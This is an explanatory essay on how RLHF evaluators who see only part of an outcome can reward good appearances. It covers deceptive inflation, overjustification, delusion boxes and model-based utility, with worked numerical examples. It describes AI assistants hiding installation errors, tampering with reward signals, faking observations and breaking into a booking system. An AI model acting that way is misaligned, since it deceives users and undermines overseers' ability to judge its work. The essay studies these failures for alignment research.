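# Estimating the actual value of consequences an AI system cannot observe

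## What separates how good an outcome looks from how good it is?

Valuing consequences that nobody has observed is a problem in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. A system's *evaluator*, the person or program that judges its work, sees only some of the work's effects and has to guess at the rest. The *actual value* of an outcome is how good it is by the goals of the people the system serves, given everything that happened. Its *apparent value* is how good someone who sees only part of it expects it to be. An *unobserved consequence* is an effect of an action that the AI, its evaluator or both do not see or do not understand when they judge the action. Developers train AI systems on evaluators' judgements, so a system can learn to produce outcomes that look better than they are.

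### States, rewards and human feedback

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by scoring what it does. The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment: for a software assistant, every file, setting and running process on the machine. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches someone, such as the log file a user opens afterwards. Different states can produce the same observation, and most of the trouble starts there. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation. *Reward* is the value of a single step, and the *return* is the total over a whole course of events. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the return of a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on as

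G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R is the reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of later steps. With γ at 1 the return is a plain sum. Training looks for the policy with the highest return on average.

Nobody can write down a reward for "a helpful answer", so developers usually learn one from people. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. Next, people pick the better of two outputs, over many pairs, and developers train a reward model to predict those picks. Finally, developers adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it close to its starting point. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls RLHF a default ingredient of many language-model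 pipelines.

To learn a reward from comparisons, one needs some account of how people choose. The usual account makes the probability of preferring outcome 1 to outcome 2 depend on the difference in their returns:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

β measures how reliably the person acts on small differences in return. If two outcomes have equal returns, the person is equally likely to choose either. With β at 1 and a difference of 4, the person has about a 98% chance of choosing the better outcome.

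In some schemes the evaluator is not a human but a second AI that makes comparisons using principles people wrote, and in others it is an automatic check that marks a final answer right or wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats human, AI and automatic evaluators all as lossy compressions of what people want, because human raters reward an authoritative tone, an AI judge passes on another model's approximation of human values, and an answer-checker ignores the steps that led to the answer. *EvalSafetyGap* more cautiously holds that a better score can accompany a better, unchanged or worse outcome, so the divergence should be measured rather than presumed. The two positions are compatible because every evaluator discards information, but the loss does harm only where the system's behaviour varies in the part the evaluator discarded.

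### A blank log

An evaluator who sees an observation forms a *belief*, a probability distribution over the courses of events that could have produced it. Apparent value is the expected return under that belief, which is the average return across those courses of events, weighted by their probabilities. Actual value is the return of the course of events that took place.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards, and adds an instruction to the command that discards any error message. The installation fails, but the log is blank, as it would be if the assistant had never tried. Suppose the evaluator thinks it 80% likely that the assistant attempted nothing, which is worth 0, and 20% likely that it hid a failure, which is worth −5. The apparent value is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1, but the actual value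 is −5, so the evaluator overestimates the outcome by 4.

| What happened | What the log shows | Actual value | Apparent value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant attempts nothing | Blank | 0 | −1 | 1 too low |
| The installation fails and the assistant hides it | Blank | −5 | −1 | 4 too high |
| The installation fails in the open | An error message | −5 | −5 | None |

The two failures do the same damage, but the hidden one looks 4 points better, and training can exploit that difference. The evaluator's suspicion also gives the idle assistant a score of −1, even though it did nothing wrong. These figures assume that the user minds only the failure. If she also dislikes having failures hidden from her, and this lowers the hidden failure's actual value by another 5 points to −10, its apparent value falls only to −2 and the overestimate doubles to 8.

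If a fifth of blank logs conceal a failure, as the evaluator believes, her estimate of −1 per blank log is correct on average, though wrong for each individual log. Her estimate is too high on average when the assistant hides failures more often than she supposes. An assistant that hides a failure every time earns −5 on average but appears to earn −1. Lang and colleagues note that, in the limiting case, an evaluator who knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its environment could give feedback that is correct on average without observing anything. They call this case unrealistic, and it is, because people evaluate a system largely to learn its policy.

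Real beliefs are also more complicated than a split between two possibilities. Nobody holds probabilities over every file on a computer, and Lang and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical to model people as forming expectations about the few features they care about. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that standard RLHF assumes evaluators consider only the events in front of them, and reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities also affected their preferences. In the paper's example, an agent can take a short path along a cliff or a long path well away from it. A person who expects a sure-footed agent will prefer the short path, but if training produces a clumsier agent than she expected, following her preference may make it fall.

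### Why a consequence goes unseen

In the blank log, someone or something removed the evidence. Evidence can also be missing without anyone hiding it, because users never see much of what an assistant does. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives an example. An AI can write that it will read each file individually and then either do so or process the whole batch with one command. The text is identical in both cases, and nine human raters could not reliably tell from it which procedure the AI had followed. A record of the commands would have shown which one it used.

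Records cannot show a consequence that has not happened yet. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes a coding model that receives good feedback whenever its changes are deployed. The code is efficient and passes its tests, but it has subtle faults that surface only after the feedback has shaped the model. An evaluator who inspected everything that existed at the time could still have missed the faults, or at least found them very hard to catch.

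People can also observe a consequence without being able to interpret what they observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a drone that streams data to a human operator from its camera and its LiDAR, a laser rangefinder that produces clouds of points. The operator and the drone receive the same data, but the operator cannot read the point clouds, so the drone's software may have much better guesses about the size and distance of the objects around it. More data would not help the operator, who needs an interpretation and a reason to trust it.

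Finally, some effects are impossible for anyone to trace. The philosopher James Lenman argued that most are. As MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set it out, his argument starts from actions that affect which people will exist. Such actions plausibly have massive and inscrutable effects down the generations, and a great many trivial actions contribute to them. If so, the foreseeable consequences are a tiny fraction of the total.

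### Who cannot see it

Whether a fact is hidden depends on the observer. Friedl and colleagues call a fact *latent* for an agent when the agent has no direct access to it at the time of a decision, and they apply the term to evaluators as well as AI systems. A *latent variable* is a fact that the agent must infer from other facts. With one AI system and one evaluator, there are four cases, depending on whether the fact is latent for both, neither, only the system, or only the evaluator.

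The evaluator may lack information that the AI system has. In an example from Dragan, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. The assistant's own records contain everything needed to judge the outcome correctly, so the difficulty is getting that information from the assistant.

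The AI can also lack information that the evaluators have. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on, while the evaluators check the answers against a different station. The outcome now looks good only to the AI, because "no wind" matches its data but the evaluators know that a gale is blowing. A capable system that learned of the jam would stop repeating the reading and infer the wind from its other measurements. Whether a system can care about the wind itself, rather than the reading, is a separate question.

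There are also consequences that neither party can observe yet. Astronomers inferred the planet Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had knowingly looked at it. It stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it by telescope in September 1846, about one degree from its calculated place. A tutoring program and the parent who pays for it are in a similar position before next summer's exam. They have only homework from which to estimate whether the lessons will help, but the exam result can later correct their guess, as Galle's observation corrected the calculation.

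Some consequences will never be traced. Someone who helps a stranger across a road holds up a few cars, which changes who meets whom that evening and, eventually, which children are born. These effects are part of the actual value of the help, since the definition counts everything that happened, but there will never be a *ground truth*, a trusted record against which to check an estimate of them. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves replies to Lenman that this need not stop anyone from deciding. She argues that when we have no reason to expect the untraceable effects to favour one option over another, it is reasonable to treat the options as equal in that respect and decide on the effects we can foresee. She limits that defence to what she calls simple sources of cluelessness, so it does not justify ignoring every remote effect.

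A better instrument or a few months' wait can move a consequence from one case to another, and developers sometimes accept the expense or delay in order to give better feedback. Friedl and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever be able to observe all the facts of interest directly.

### Good by whose lights?

The −5 in the blank-log example represents how much a user minds a failed installation. We can ask her about that because it is a familiar event. It is harder to say what makes a consequence good or bad for someone who has never seen it and may never have thought about it. There are two possible standards, and philosophers have long argued about similar ones.

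One standard keeps the person's present goals and corrects only the facts. For example, a man reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. A comment on a LessWrong post co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88 gives a procedure for such cases: model how the man decides, separate what he ultimately wants from what he believes, replace his false beliefs with true ones, and run the decision again. He wants water, so in the corrected model he leaves the glass alone.

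The main objection is that present goals can themselves result from ignorance. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. A defender can answer that the woman really wanted a happy marriage, and that marrying the sweetheart was a mistaken means to it. That may well be true of her, but the answer depends on telling ends from means, and people's choices do not reveal which is which. Lang and colleagues cite a result by Mindermann and Armstrong that, without further assumptions, one cannot learn from behaviour both how a person chooses and what the person values. Present goals also conflict. Dragan gives the example of an addict who, in the moment, rates a system well for feeding her habit and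 poorly for helping her quit, although she would ideally like to be rid of the habit. "Her present goals" could refer to either desire.

The rival standard is what the evaluator would say if fully informed. Henry Sidgwick considered a version in 1874, in which a man's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him. Taken literally, this gives wrong answers in some minor cases. As crazy88's post observes, someone who wants to see a film should look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no wish to look. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a more serious case in which a labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and longs to prove theorems. That longing has little bearing on what would make the labourer's own life go well. Peter Railton's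 1986 repair treats the informed self as an adviser, so that what counts is what the informed person would want the actual person to want, in the actual person's situation.

The main objection to this standard is that becoming informed may change a person's goals, so the informed self may no longer want what the original person wants. Shemmer supposes that the informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the evidence permits but does not require, and now wishes the same for the person he used to be. It is hard to see why that wish should define what is good for the unconverted man. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, goes further and criticizes the ideal of a bird's-eye view over all the lives a person might lead. To appreciate some of those lives, one must become a certain sort of person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a woman who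 hurts her friends by freely listing their faults. An adviser needs empathy to grasp the hurt, but the woman may have none and may not care what her empathetic counterpart recommends. She may object, in Rosati's phrase, that the informed person is "not really her". Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness and still have a settled character from which to prefer either.

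The replies to this objection vary in strength. Norlin observes that it applies only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. An account that requires only what she is capable of knowing might survive. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals about whom to become are already part of what motivates her, so the standard can take them into account. Crazy88's post proposes a sort of parliament in which many simulated versions of a person, informed in different ways, vote and bargain, so no single adviser needs to have lived every life. The post doesn't settle which versions get a seat, and it admits that choosing them at random could leave the vote to versions who are mad.

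The philosopher David Enoch raises a challenge to both standards. He asks why a person's desires should be corrected at all if they are what make things good for her. We clean a watch so that it tracks a time that doesn't depend on the watch, but on this view desires have nothing independent to track. Sobel replies that the correction makes desires accurate about the option, just as people at a careful tasting cleanse their palates between ice creams so that each preference concerns the ice cream and not the toothpaste. This seems right, and it supports the modest standard better than the ambitious one. It justifies telling the diner how the assistant got her table, but gives much less reason to defer to her once further learning has turned her into a different person.

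For the diner and the user with the blank log, the standards agree, because almost anyone who learned what had happened would rate the outcome lower without changing their goals. The formal work uses present goals by construction. Lang and colleagues give the evaluator one fixed reward function and let information change only her beliefs, which is why the overestimate of 4 is a definite number. If her goals also changed as she learned, there would be no single return to measure the error against, and its size would depend on which goals were used.

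## Can a system have goals about things it cannot sense?

An AI system receives only observations and perhaps a reward signal, but most of what people want from it concerns the world beyond those inputs. Suppose someone wants an AI to put one apricot on a plate. A camera sends the system video of the room, and a person watching presses a button, worth a reward of 1, whenever she sees an apricot on the plate. As long as she presses it only for real apricots, learning to earn the reward means learning to deliver the fruit. A more capable system could also earn the reward without delivering an apricot, by using a wax one or jamming the button down. Developers could add a signal that reports tampering with the button, but a capable enough system could tamper with that signal as well.

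### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs a *delusion box*. They split the world into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a delusion box, which every observation passes through before reaching the agent. The agent writes the box's program as part of each action. The program initially passes everything on unchanged. They then ask which kinds of agent would rewrite the program, assuming the agent has unlimited computing power and has explored enough to be confident that the box exists.

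One of their agents maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. If p is the probability it assigns to the box's existence, using the box is worth at least p per step. Let r be the average reward for honest work in a world that has a box. Even if honest work earned the full 1 in every world without one, its value would be at most pr + (1 − p). The box therefore wins once

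p > 1 / (2 − r)

The agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. It does not have to blind itself, because it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact.

Changing what the agent seeks does little to stop it from using the delusion box, which lets it program its own observations. An agent with a goal defined over its observations uses the box to show itself the shortest sequence that counts as success. An agent that seeks to predict its next observation uses it to make its observations easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, since it learns nothing about the world from output it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs.

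Self-deception of this kind does not necessarily make an agent passive. Ring and Orseau also consider a version where the environment can alter the agent's code. They argue that, under simplifying conditions, the best reward-maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact, because a change to its code could end its perfect reward.

### Scoring the modelled world

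The alternative is to define the goal over the world as the system models it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out how this could work. The agent keeps a history of its actions and observations and looks for the model that best explains them, with a preference for shorter models. It uses that model to work out how probable each possible hidden state of the world is. A *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to how good a state is, then scores the states, and the agent averages the scores:

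u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the model, z is one possible course of hidden states, and the sum runs over all possible z. Finally, the agent predicts the histories that each action could lead to and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose fetching a real apricot works 90% of the time, because the shop sometimes has none, and a wax apricot fools the watcher 99% of the time. The utility function assigns 1 to any state with a real apricot on the plate and 0 to every other state.

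| Action | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an apricot | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Put out a wax apricot | 0.99 | 0 |
| Jam the button | 1 | 0 |

A reward-maximizer jams the button, but an agent that scores the plate in its model goes to the shop, because the model predicts that jamming the button would leave the plate empty. If it did jam the button, the resulting presses would not mislead it, because its history includes its own actions and the jamming best explains the presses. Hibbard stresses this point because an agent whose utility ignored its actions could not take account of having blinded itself.

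Dewey (2011) had already proposed a related design, the observation-utility maximizer, in *Learning What to Value*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, explains how this design differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that wants high output from a reward mechanism has a motive to hack the mechanism. If the agent instead uses the current mechanism to score each plan's predicted outcome, a plan to hack the mechanism scores poorly.

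An observation-utility agent has no motive to tamper with its utility function, but it may still have a motive to tamper with its sensors. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns to build bridges from examples, using a classifier that sorts observations into "bridge built" and everything else. An observation-utility agent could satisfy that classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. To remove both motives, the agent has to score plans with its present utility function and apply that function to the modelled state of the world, not to predicted observations.

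Such an agent can also have a positive reason to keep its sensors accurate. Hibbard's example is a world of three bits. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The bits move through a fixed cycle, except that on each step one visible bit has a 1% chance of being flipped. The hidden bit always has the value that this visible bit had one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching is always right. The agent can also overwrite what it sees with anything it chooses. If it does so for one step, it has to predict the bit it missed, and its next guess is right only 99% of the time. If it keeps overwriting, the errors accumulate until its guesses are no better than chance, so faking its observations only lowers its score.

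Hibbard proves this for the example but offers no proof for agents in general. The positive reason for an agent to leave its sensors uncovered also depends on the world being partly unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model could work everything out without looking, so it would neither lose nor gain by covering its sensors. The utility is also only as good as the model. On his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

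A system can have goals about things it cannot sense, at least in principle, as people often do. Hibbard, for example, cannot see his dogs as he writes, but he judges that they are reasonably happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen.

### Finding the apricot in the model

The table above is based on the assumption that something in the system's model corresponds to an apricot on a plate and that the designer can identify it. In chess this is easy because the designer writes the model. In the physical world the system has to learn its model, so the designer must state the goal before knowing what the model will contain. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, perhaps a description with pictures and measurements, which an algorithm later matches to a structure in the learned model. For a utility function of "1 when John Smith is healthy", the algorithm must find one match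 for John Smith and another for his health.

In the three-bit world, the specification is "the variable that is not observed", which works because there is only one. If the model had two unobserved variables, it would be unclear which one the agent should care about. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the world to avoid this ambiguity.

Researchers call the general task *ontology identification*, an ontology being the set of kinds of things a model uses to describe the world. A learned model might predict the room very well using features that have no human names, none of which neatly corresponds to "apricot". The match can also break later if the system replaces its model with a better one that has no counterpart to the old variable. *Embedded Agency* calls this an ontological crisis and lists it as an open problem.

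*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, calls this the problem of *generalizable environmental goals*. It describes the work of Dewey and Hibbard as a good framework that leaves the hardest parts unspecified. The designer still has to specify what a state of the world is, which utility functions are possible and how probable each is, and how observations bear on which one is right. The agenda credits Everitt and Hutter with progress on the last of these. In some cases, a designer can specify an agent that treats reward as evidence about the utility function instead of as success. If the watcher presses the reward button, such an agent takes this as evidence that she saw what she wanted, but it learns nothing from a press it caused itself.

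Taylor and colleagues also sketch a way to point at a goal without naming any variable. A person puts a sandwich in a room while the system watches, and the system records which state it takes the world to be in. Call this goal state G. A function φ reduces any state S to a short list of numbers, and the utility of a state depends on how close its numbers are to those of the goal:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

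Whether U can favour a real sandwich over a fake one depends on φ. Suppose that in state A there is a real sandwich in the room. In state B, the system has put a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into approving. The immediate observations are the same in both states, but moving the camera would show another view of the sandwich in A and reveal the photograph in B. If the system chooses φ so that future observations are easy to predict from φ(S), then φ(A) and φ(B) will plausibly differ, and U can favour A.

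State C is harder to distinguish from A because the system has unplugged its sensors and plugged in a virtual world in which every future observation will match those from A, whatever the system does. Predictions of future observations therefore can't separate the two states, so Taylor and colleagues look at the past. Just before C, the system could still have stepped back and seen an empty table, so φ should place that earlier moment far from A. If φ is also a "slow" function, one that cannot change much in a single step, it must place C near the earlier moment and therefore far from A. For example, if the earlier moment is 10 units from A and φ can move by at most 1 unit per step, C must be at least 9 units from A.

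This is ingenious, but the guarantee covers only one step. A system that entered its virtual world gradually could cover the 10 units in ten small steps. The limit also can't be too strict, because putting a real sandwich on the empty table achieves the goal rather quickly. Taylor and colleagues say the idea needs formal and experimental work. They also doubt that a system would build a virtual world to avoid something as easy as fetching a sandwich, and expect this problem mainly with very difficult tasks.

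### Learning the goal from labels

Demski's comparison explains why examples alone are unlikely to give a system goals about things it cannot sense. The simplest approach, a classifier over observations, needs counterexamples for every trick, such as putting a television or a painted backdrop in front of the camera. Designers cannot list all the tricks in advance, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

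A better approach, which Demski calls model-utility learning, is to learn the world model and the goal separately. The system learns the model only by trying to predict well, and a classifier then learns from labelled examples which modelled states contain a bridge. If a trick comes up that nobody anticipated, the classifier may reject it for the right reason, which is that the modelled state contains no bridge. The approach also helps somewhat with ontological crises, because the system can retrain the classifier on the original examples when the model changes.

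Yet the labels came from people, and the model includes those people. The hypothesis that "bridge" means *whatever people labelled as a bridge for this system* fits the examples at least as well as the hypothesis that it means an actual bridge. It fits better whenever someone made a mistake. If a labeller mistook a small peach for an apricot, "someone recorded an apricot" matches the label better than "an apricot is on the plate". Adding counterexamples does not help, because an example that ruled out the labelling hypothesis would need both a positive and a negative label. A learner might still settle on the intended concept because it is simpler, but the labels do not guarantee this.

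Demski suggests asking people about hypotheses as well as examples. They might identify the bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything, so that "a bridge" and "labelled as a bridge" give different answers. He is unsure how this should work in detail. The approach also requires explaining the system's learned model to people, which is about as hard as getting a model to report hidden facts.

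### What a person's concepts refer to

Even perfect labels would leave a difficulty with human values. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are functions of latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. They care about the real state of these things rather than their own estimates of it, and this includes the happiness of people they will never meet. But these things are variables in a person's model of the world, and some of those variables correspond to nothing real. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to seem happy to her. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her.

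Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to determine which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model will also adopt its errors and predict badly. If the AI uses a better model of its own, the things the person values may not be defined in that model.

Asking people to rank outcomes does not solve this problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks which she prefers. In some of those worlds a genocide is quietly taking place, but she notices it only if the pictures include a news report of mass graves. The AI learns to keep such things out of the news. Watching what people do is no better, because we cannot infer from someone's choices how much she values things those choices cannot affect.

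The ghost is an extreme case, and Wentworth grants that many concepts refer to something. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and you can learn about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different model could find the same pattern because it is useful for prediction. By that reasoning, "apricot" probably refers to something too, but it is less certain that "a fair settlement" or "a good education" does.

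Demski, in a comment on Wentworth's post, doubts that a general method for matching concepts is the right goal. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and its user does not, she can have good reason to distrust its plans even if it has her utility function exactly right, so what she trusts matters as well as what she values. He adds that people have often discovered that something they valued was not real, and that an AI should learn which ways of handling such a discovery they would endorse. For the person who lights incense for ghosts, this could mean learning whether she would still want the ritual for its own sake. This seems a sensible way to handle the failures, but the ordinary cases still need some account of what the apricot is.

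A system trained on human writing can know what people mean by "apricot". That may solve much of the matching problem, but it does not make the system pursue apricots. For example, a system trained to maximize presses of a button might understand exactly what a person means when she promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. It could still give her a design with side effects that she won't notice until after she has pressed the button.

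Another option is to define the goal in terms of people instead of apricots and have the system pursue whatever they want. *Embedded Agency* points out that the system would have to identify "humans" reliably, and that it might find it easier to change what they want than to provide it, for example with a drug that makes people care only about the drug. Scoring every plan by what people want now would remove that motive, just as scoring with the present utility function removes the motive to hack the scorer. But the system would then also discount changes of mind that people had good reasons for.

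*Embedded Agency* gives more weight to how feedback reaches the system. In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback about a state comes from that same state, so a corrupted state can inflate its own score. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupling the two, so that feedback about one state comes from another. For example, the system would no longer rely on a drugged person to judge whether drugging her was a good idea. The survey still considers specifying the goal an unsolved problem.

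### Are rewards over observations bound to fail?

The researcher Alex Turner once argued for a stronger conclusion. He thought it might be impossible to get good behaviour from a capable, far-sighted system that sees only part of the world, even if the system never tampered with its reward. This would apply even to a reward function that rated each camera image as a wise and moral person would after long reflection. A black image could come from a lens cap or a disaster, and a picture of people dying could be a flawless fake. As with the blank log, a reward computed from the observation alone must be the same in either case.

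That much is correct, but the behaviour can still be good. A reward only has to make a good course of action score highest, not measure the value of every state. If the system can get an image of an apricot only by fetching one, rewarding the image works well. Turner himself concluded that whether a reward function is aligned depends on the environment. He also exempted from his argument methods in which people grade whole sequences of observations, and situations in which the system sees everything.

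His conclusion does hold when the system can get the same observations another way. A system with a perfect delusion box can reproduce any sequence of observations that honest work would give it, so no reward computed from observations alone can be higher for honest work than for the box's imitation of it. Grading whole sequences of observations does not help in this case, but grading a record of the system's actions would, provided the box cannot alter that record, because it would include the command that programmed the box.

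Turner no longer endorses the argument because he came to think it was a mistake to treat a reward function as a specification of the system's goal. In many training methods, the reward for an episode determines how strongly training reinforces what the system did in that episode. Turner compares reward to a learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the system's parameters. A system trained this way need not have reward as its goal or behave as the best possible reward-maximizer would.

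The withdrawal is right that "this policy would maximize the reward" does not imply "training will produce this policy". If no episode includes a wax apricot, training never reinforces the use of one, and the system may end up with habits that are about real fruit. For the same reason, a flawless reward would not guarantee a flawless goal. Ring and Orseau's results still hold, because their agents maximize expected reward by definition. The worry also still applies to any system that searches for plans with a high predicted reward. For other systems, the question is which actions earned approval during training. If the watcher ever rewards a wax apricot because it looked real to her, she strengthens whatever produced it.

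## Why does feedback from people who see only part reward good appearances?

People who reward something that only looks good may be judging sensibly from what they can see. The error may come from how the training method interprets their judgement. Lang and colleagues show that standard RLHF trains a system to maximize apparent value when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened. They also identify the kinds of bad behaviour this produces.

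### What the comparisons teach

An evaluator who compares two runs of a software assistant sees only their logs. She tends to pick the log of the run she expects to have the higher return. The usual formula for her choice therefore uses these expected returns, the logs' apparent values A₁ and A₂, in place of the actual returns.

Standard RLHF does not make that substitution. It treats her choice as a comparison of everything that happened in the two runs. If P is the probability that she picks the first log, working backwards from her choices gives

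log(P / (1 − P)) / β = A₁ − A₂

and the method takes the answer to be a difference in actual return.

In the blank-log example, the hidden failure looks 4 points better than the open one, so if β is 1, the evaluator picks the hidden failure about 98% of the time. Someone who had seen both runs in full and cared only about the failure would have picked it half the time. From the evaluator's choices, the reward model learns that discarding the error message is worth 4 points. More comparisons of the same kind only make that estimate more precise.

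Lang and colleagues prove the general result for unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, meaning that the same course of events always produces the same log. Under these conditions, the best policy by the learned reward is the one with the highest apparent value on average. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The proof also assumes that people choose according to the formula. People don't quite do this, but Lang and colleagues consider the assumption generous and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

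### Looking better and being worse

For a single course of events, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which apparent value exceeds actual value, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which apparent value falls short, or zero if it doesn't. Averaged over everything a policy does, these errors account for the whole gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is:

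average apparent value − average actual value = average overestimation − average underestimation

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and training can select for this behavior in a system that has no intention to deceive.

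A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower average actual value. It gives up actual value to correct the evaluator's underestimate. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

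Their Theorem 4.5 shows that these are the only ways to fail when observations are deterministic. Suppose training has found a policy with the highest possible apparent value but not the highest possible actual value. Compared with a policy that has the highest actual value but not the highest apparent value, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The learned policy looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse, so the gap between its apparent and actual value must be larger. By the equation above, this requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

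The theorem describes the form a failure takes, but not its size or frequency. There is no failure if the policy that looks best is also the best. Overestimation doesn't prove that a system chose badly, either. In one of Lang and colleagues' constructed cases, the best available action looks better than it is because the evaluator can't distinguish its result from a more valuable outcome, which the assistant could have attempted but would probably have missed.

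### How much suspicion stops an assistant from hiding errors?

In the full version of the CUDA example, the assistant first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which is worth 10 points if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. If it tries, it can leave error messages on or discard them. A success appears in the log either way, but discarding the messages hides a failure, which subtracts another *r* points because the user dislikes concealment. When the log shows the driver installation but nothing about CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability *p*ₕ to a hidden failure and 1 − *p*ₕ to the assistant having stopped.

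With *r* at 1, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these totals:

| Chance that CUDA installs | After the drivers, the assistant | Actual value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries, with error messages on | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries, with error messages discarded | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
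| 10% | Tries, with error messages on | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries, with error messages discarded | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half the time, the assistant should attempt it with error messages on. An evaluator who is 50% suspicious when no error messages appear will still teach the assistant to discard them, because discarding them looks a full point better. If the evaluator is 90% suspicious, leaving the messages on looks slightly better.

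To find where the behaviour changes, compare the two kinds of failure. An open failure leaves a total of 1 − 5 = −4. A silent log appears to be worth 1 − *p*ₕ(5 + *r*). Hiding errors pays whenever the silent log looks better, which is when

*p*ₕ < 5 / (5 + *r*)

When *r* is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so training favours leaving the messages on only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a concealed failure. The threshold falls as the user objects more strongly to concealment. If the user minds concealment as much as the failure itself, *r* is 5 and the threshold is 50%.

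Suspicion can also distort training by penalising an innocent assistant. When CUDA installs only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but no level of suspicion will teach it to. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while trying to install CUDA and discarding any errors leaves either the same silent log or, occasionally, a success. Training therefore favours hiding errors when suspicion is below 83%. Above that, it favours attempting an installation that will probably fail and leaving the error messages on, because even a visible failure looks better than silence. This second case is overjustification, and it gives the user −2.5 instead of the 1 from stopping. Lang and colleagues show that the same thing happens for every chance of success between zero and one in three.

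### How little trust makes needless detail pay?

In the other installer example, the assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails, so silence can mean either a quiet success or no attempt. A "verbose" setting also reports successes, but with a long output that the user would rather not see and that costs her *r* points. A success is otherwise worth 5 and a failure −1. The evaluator's trust is the probability she gives to a quiet success when the log is silent. With *r* at 1 and an even chance of success, the values counted from the point where Python is installed are:

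| After Python, the assistant | Actual value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If *p* is the chance of success, verbose logging looks best when trust is below

(*p*(6 − *r*) − 1) / 5

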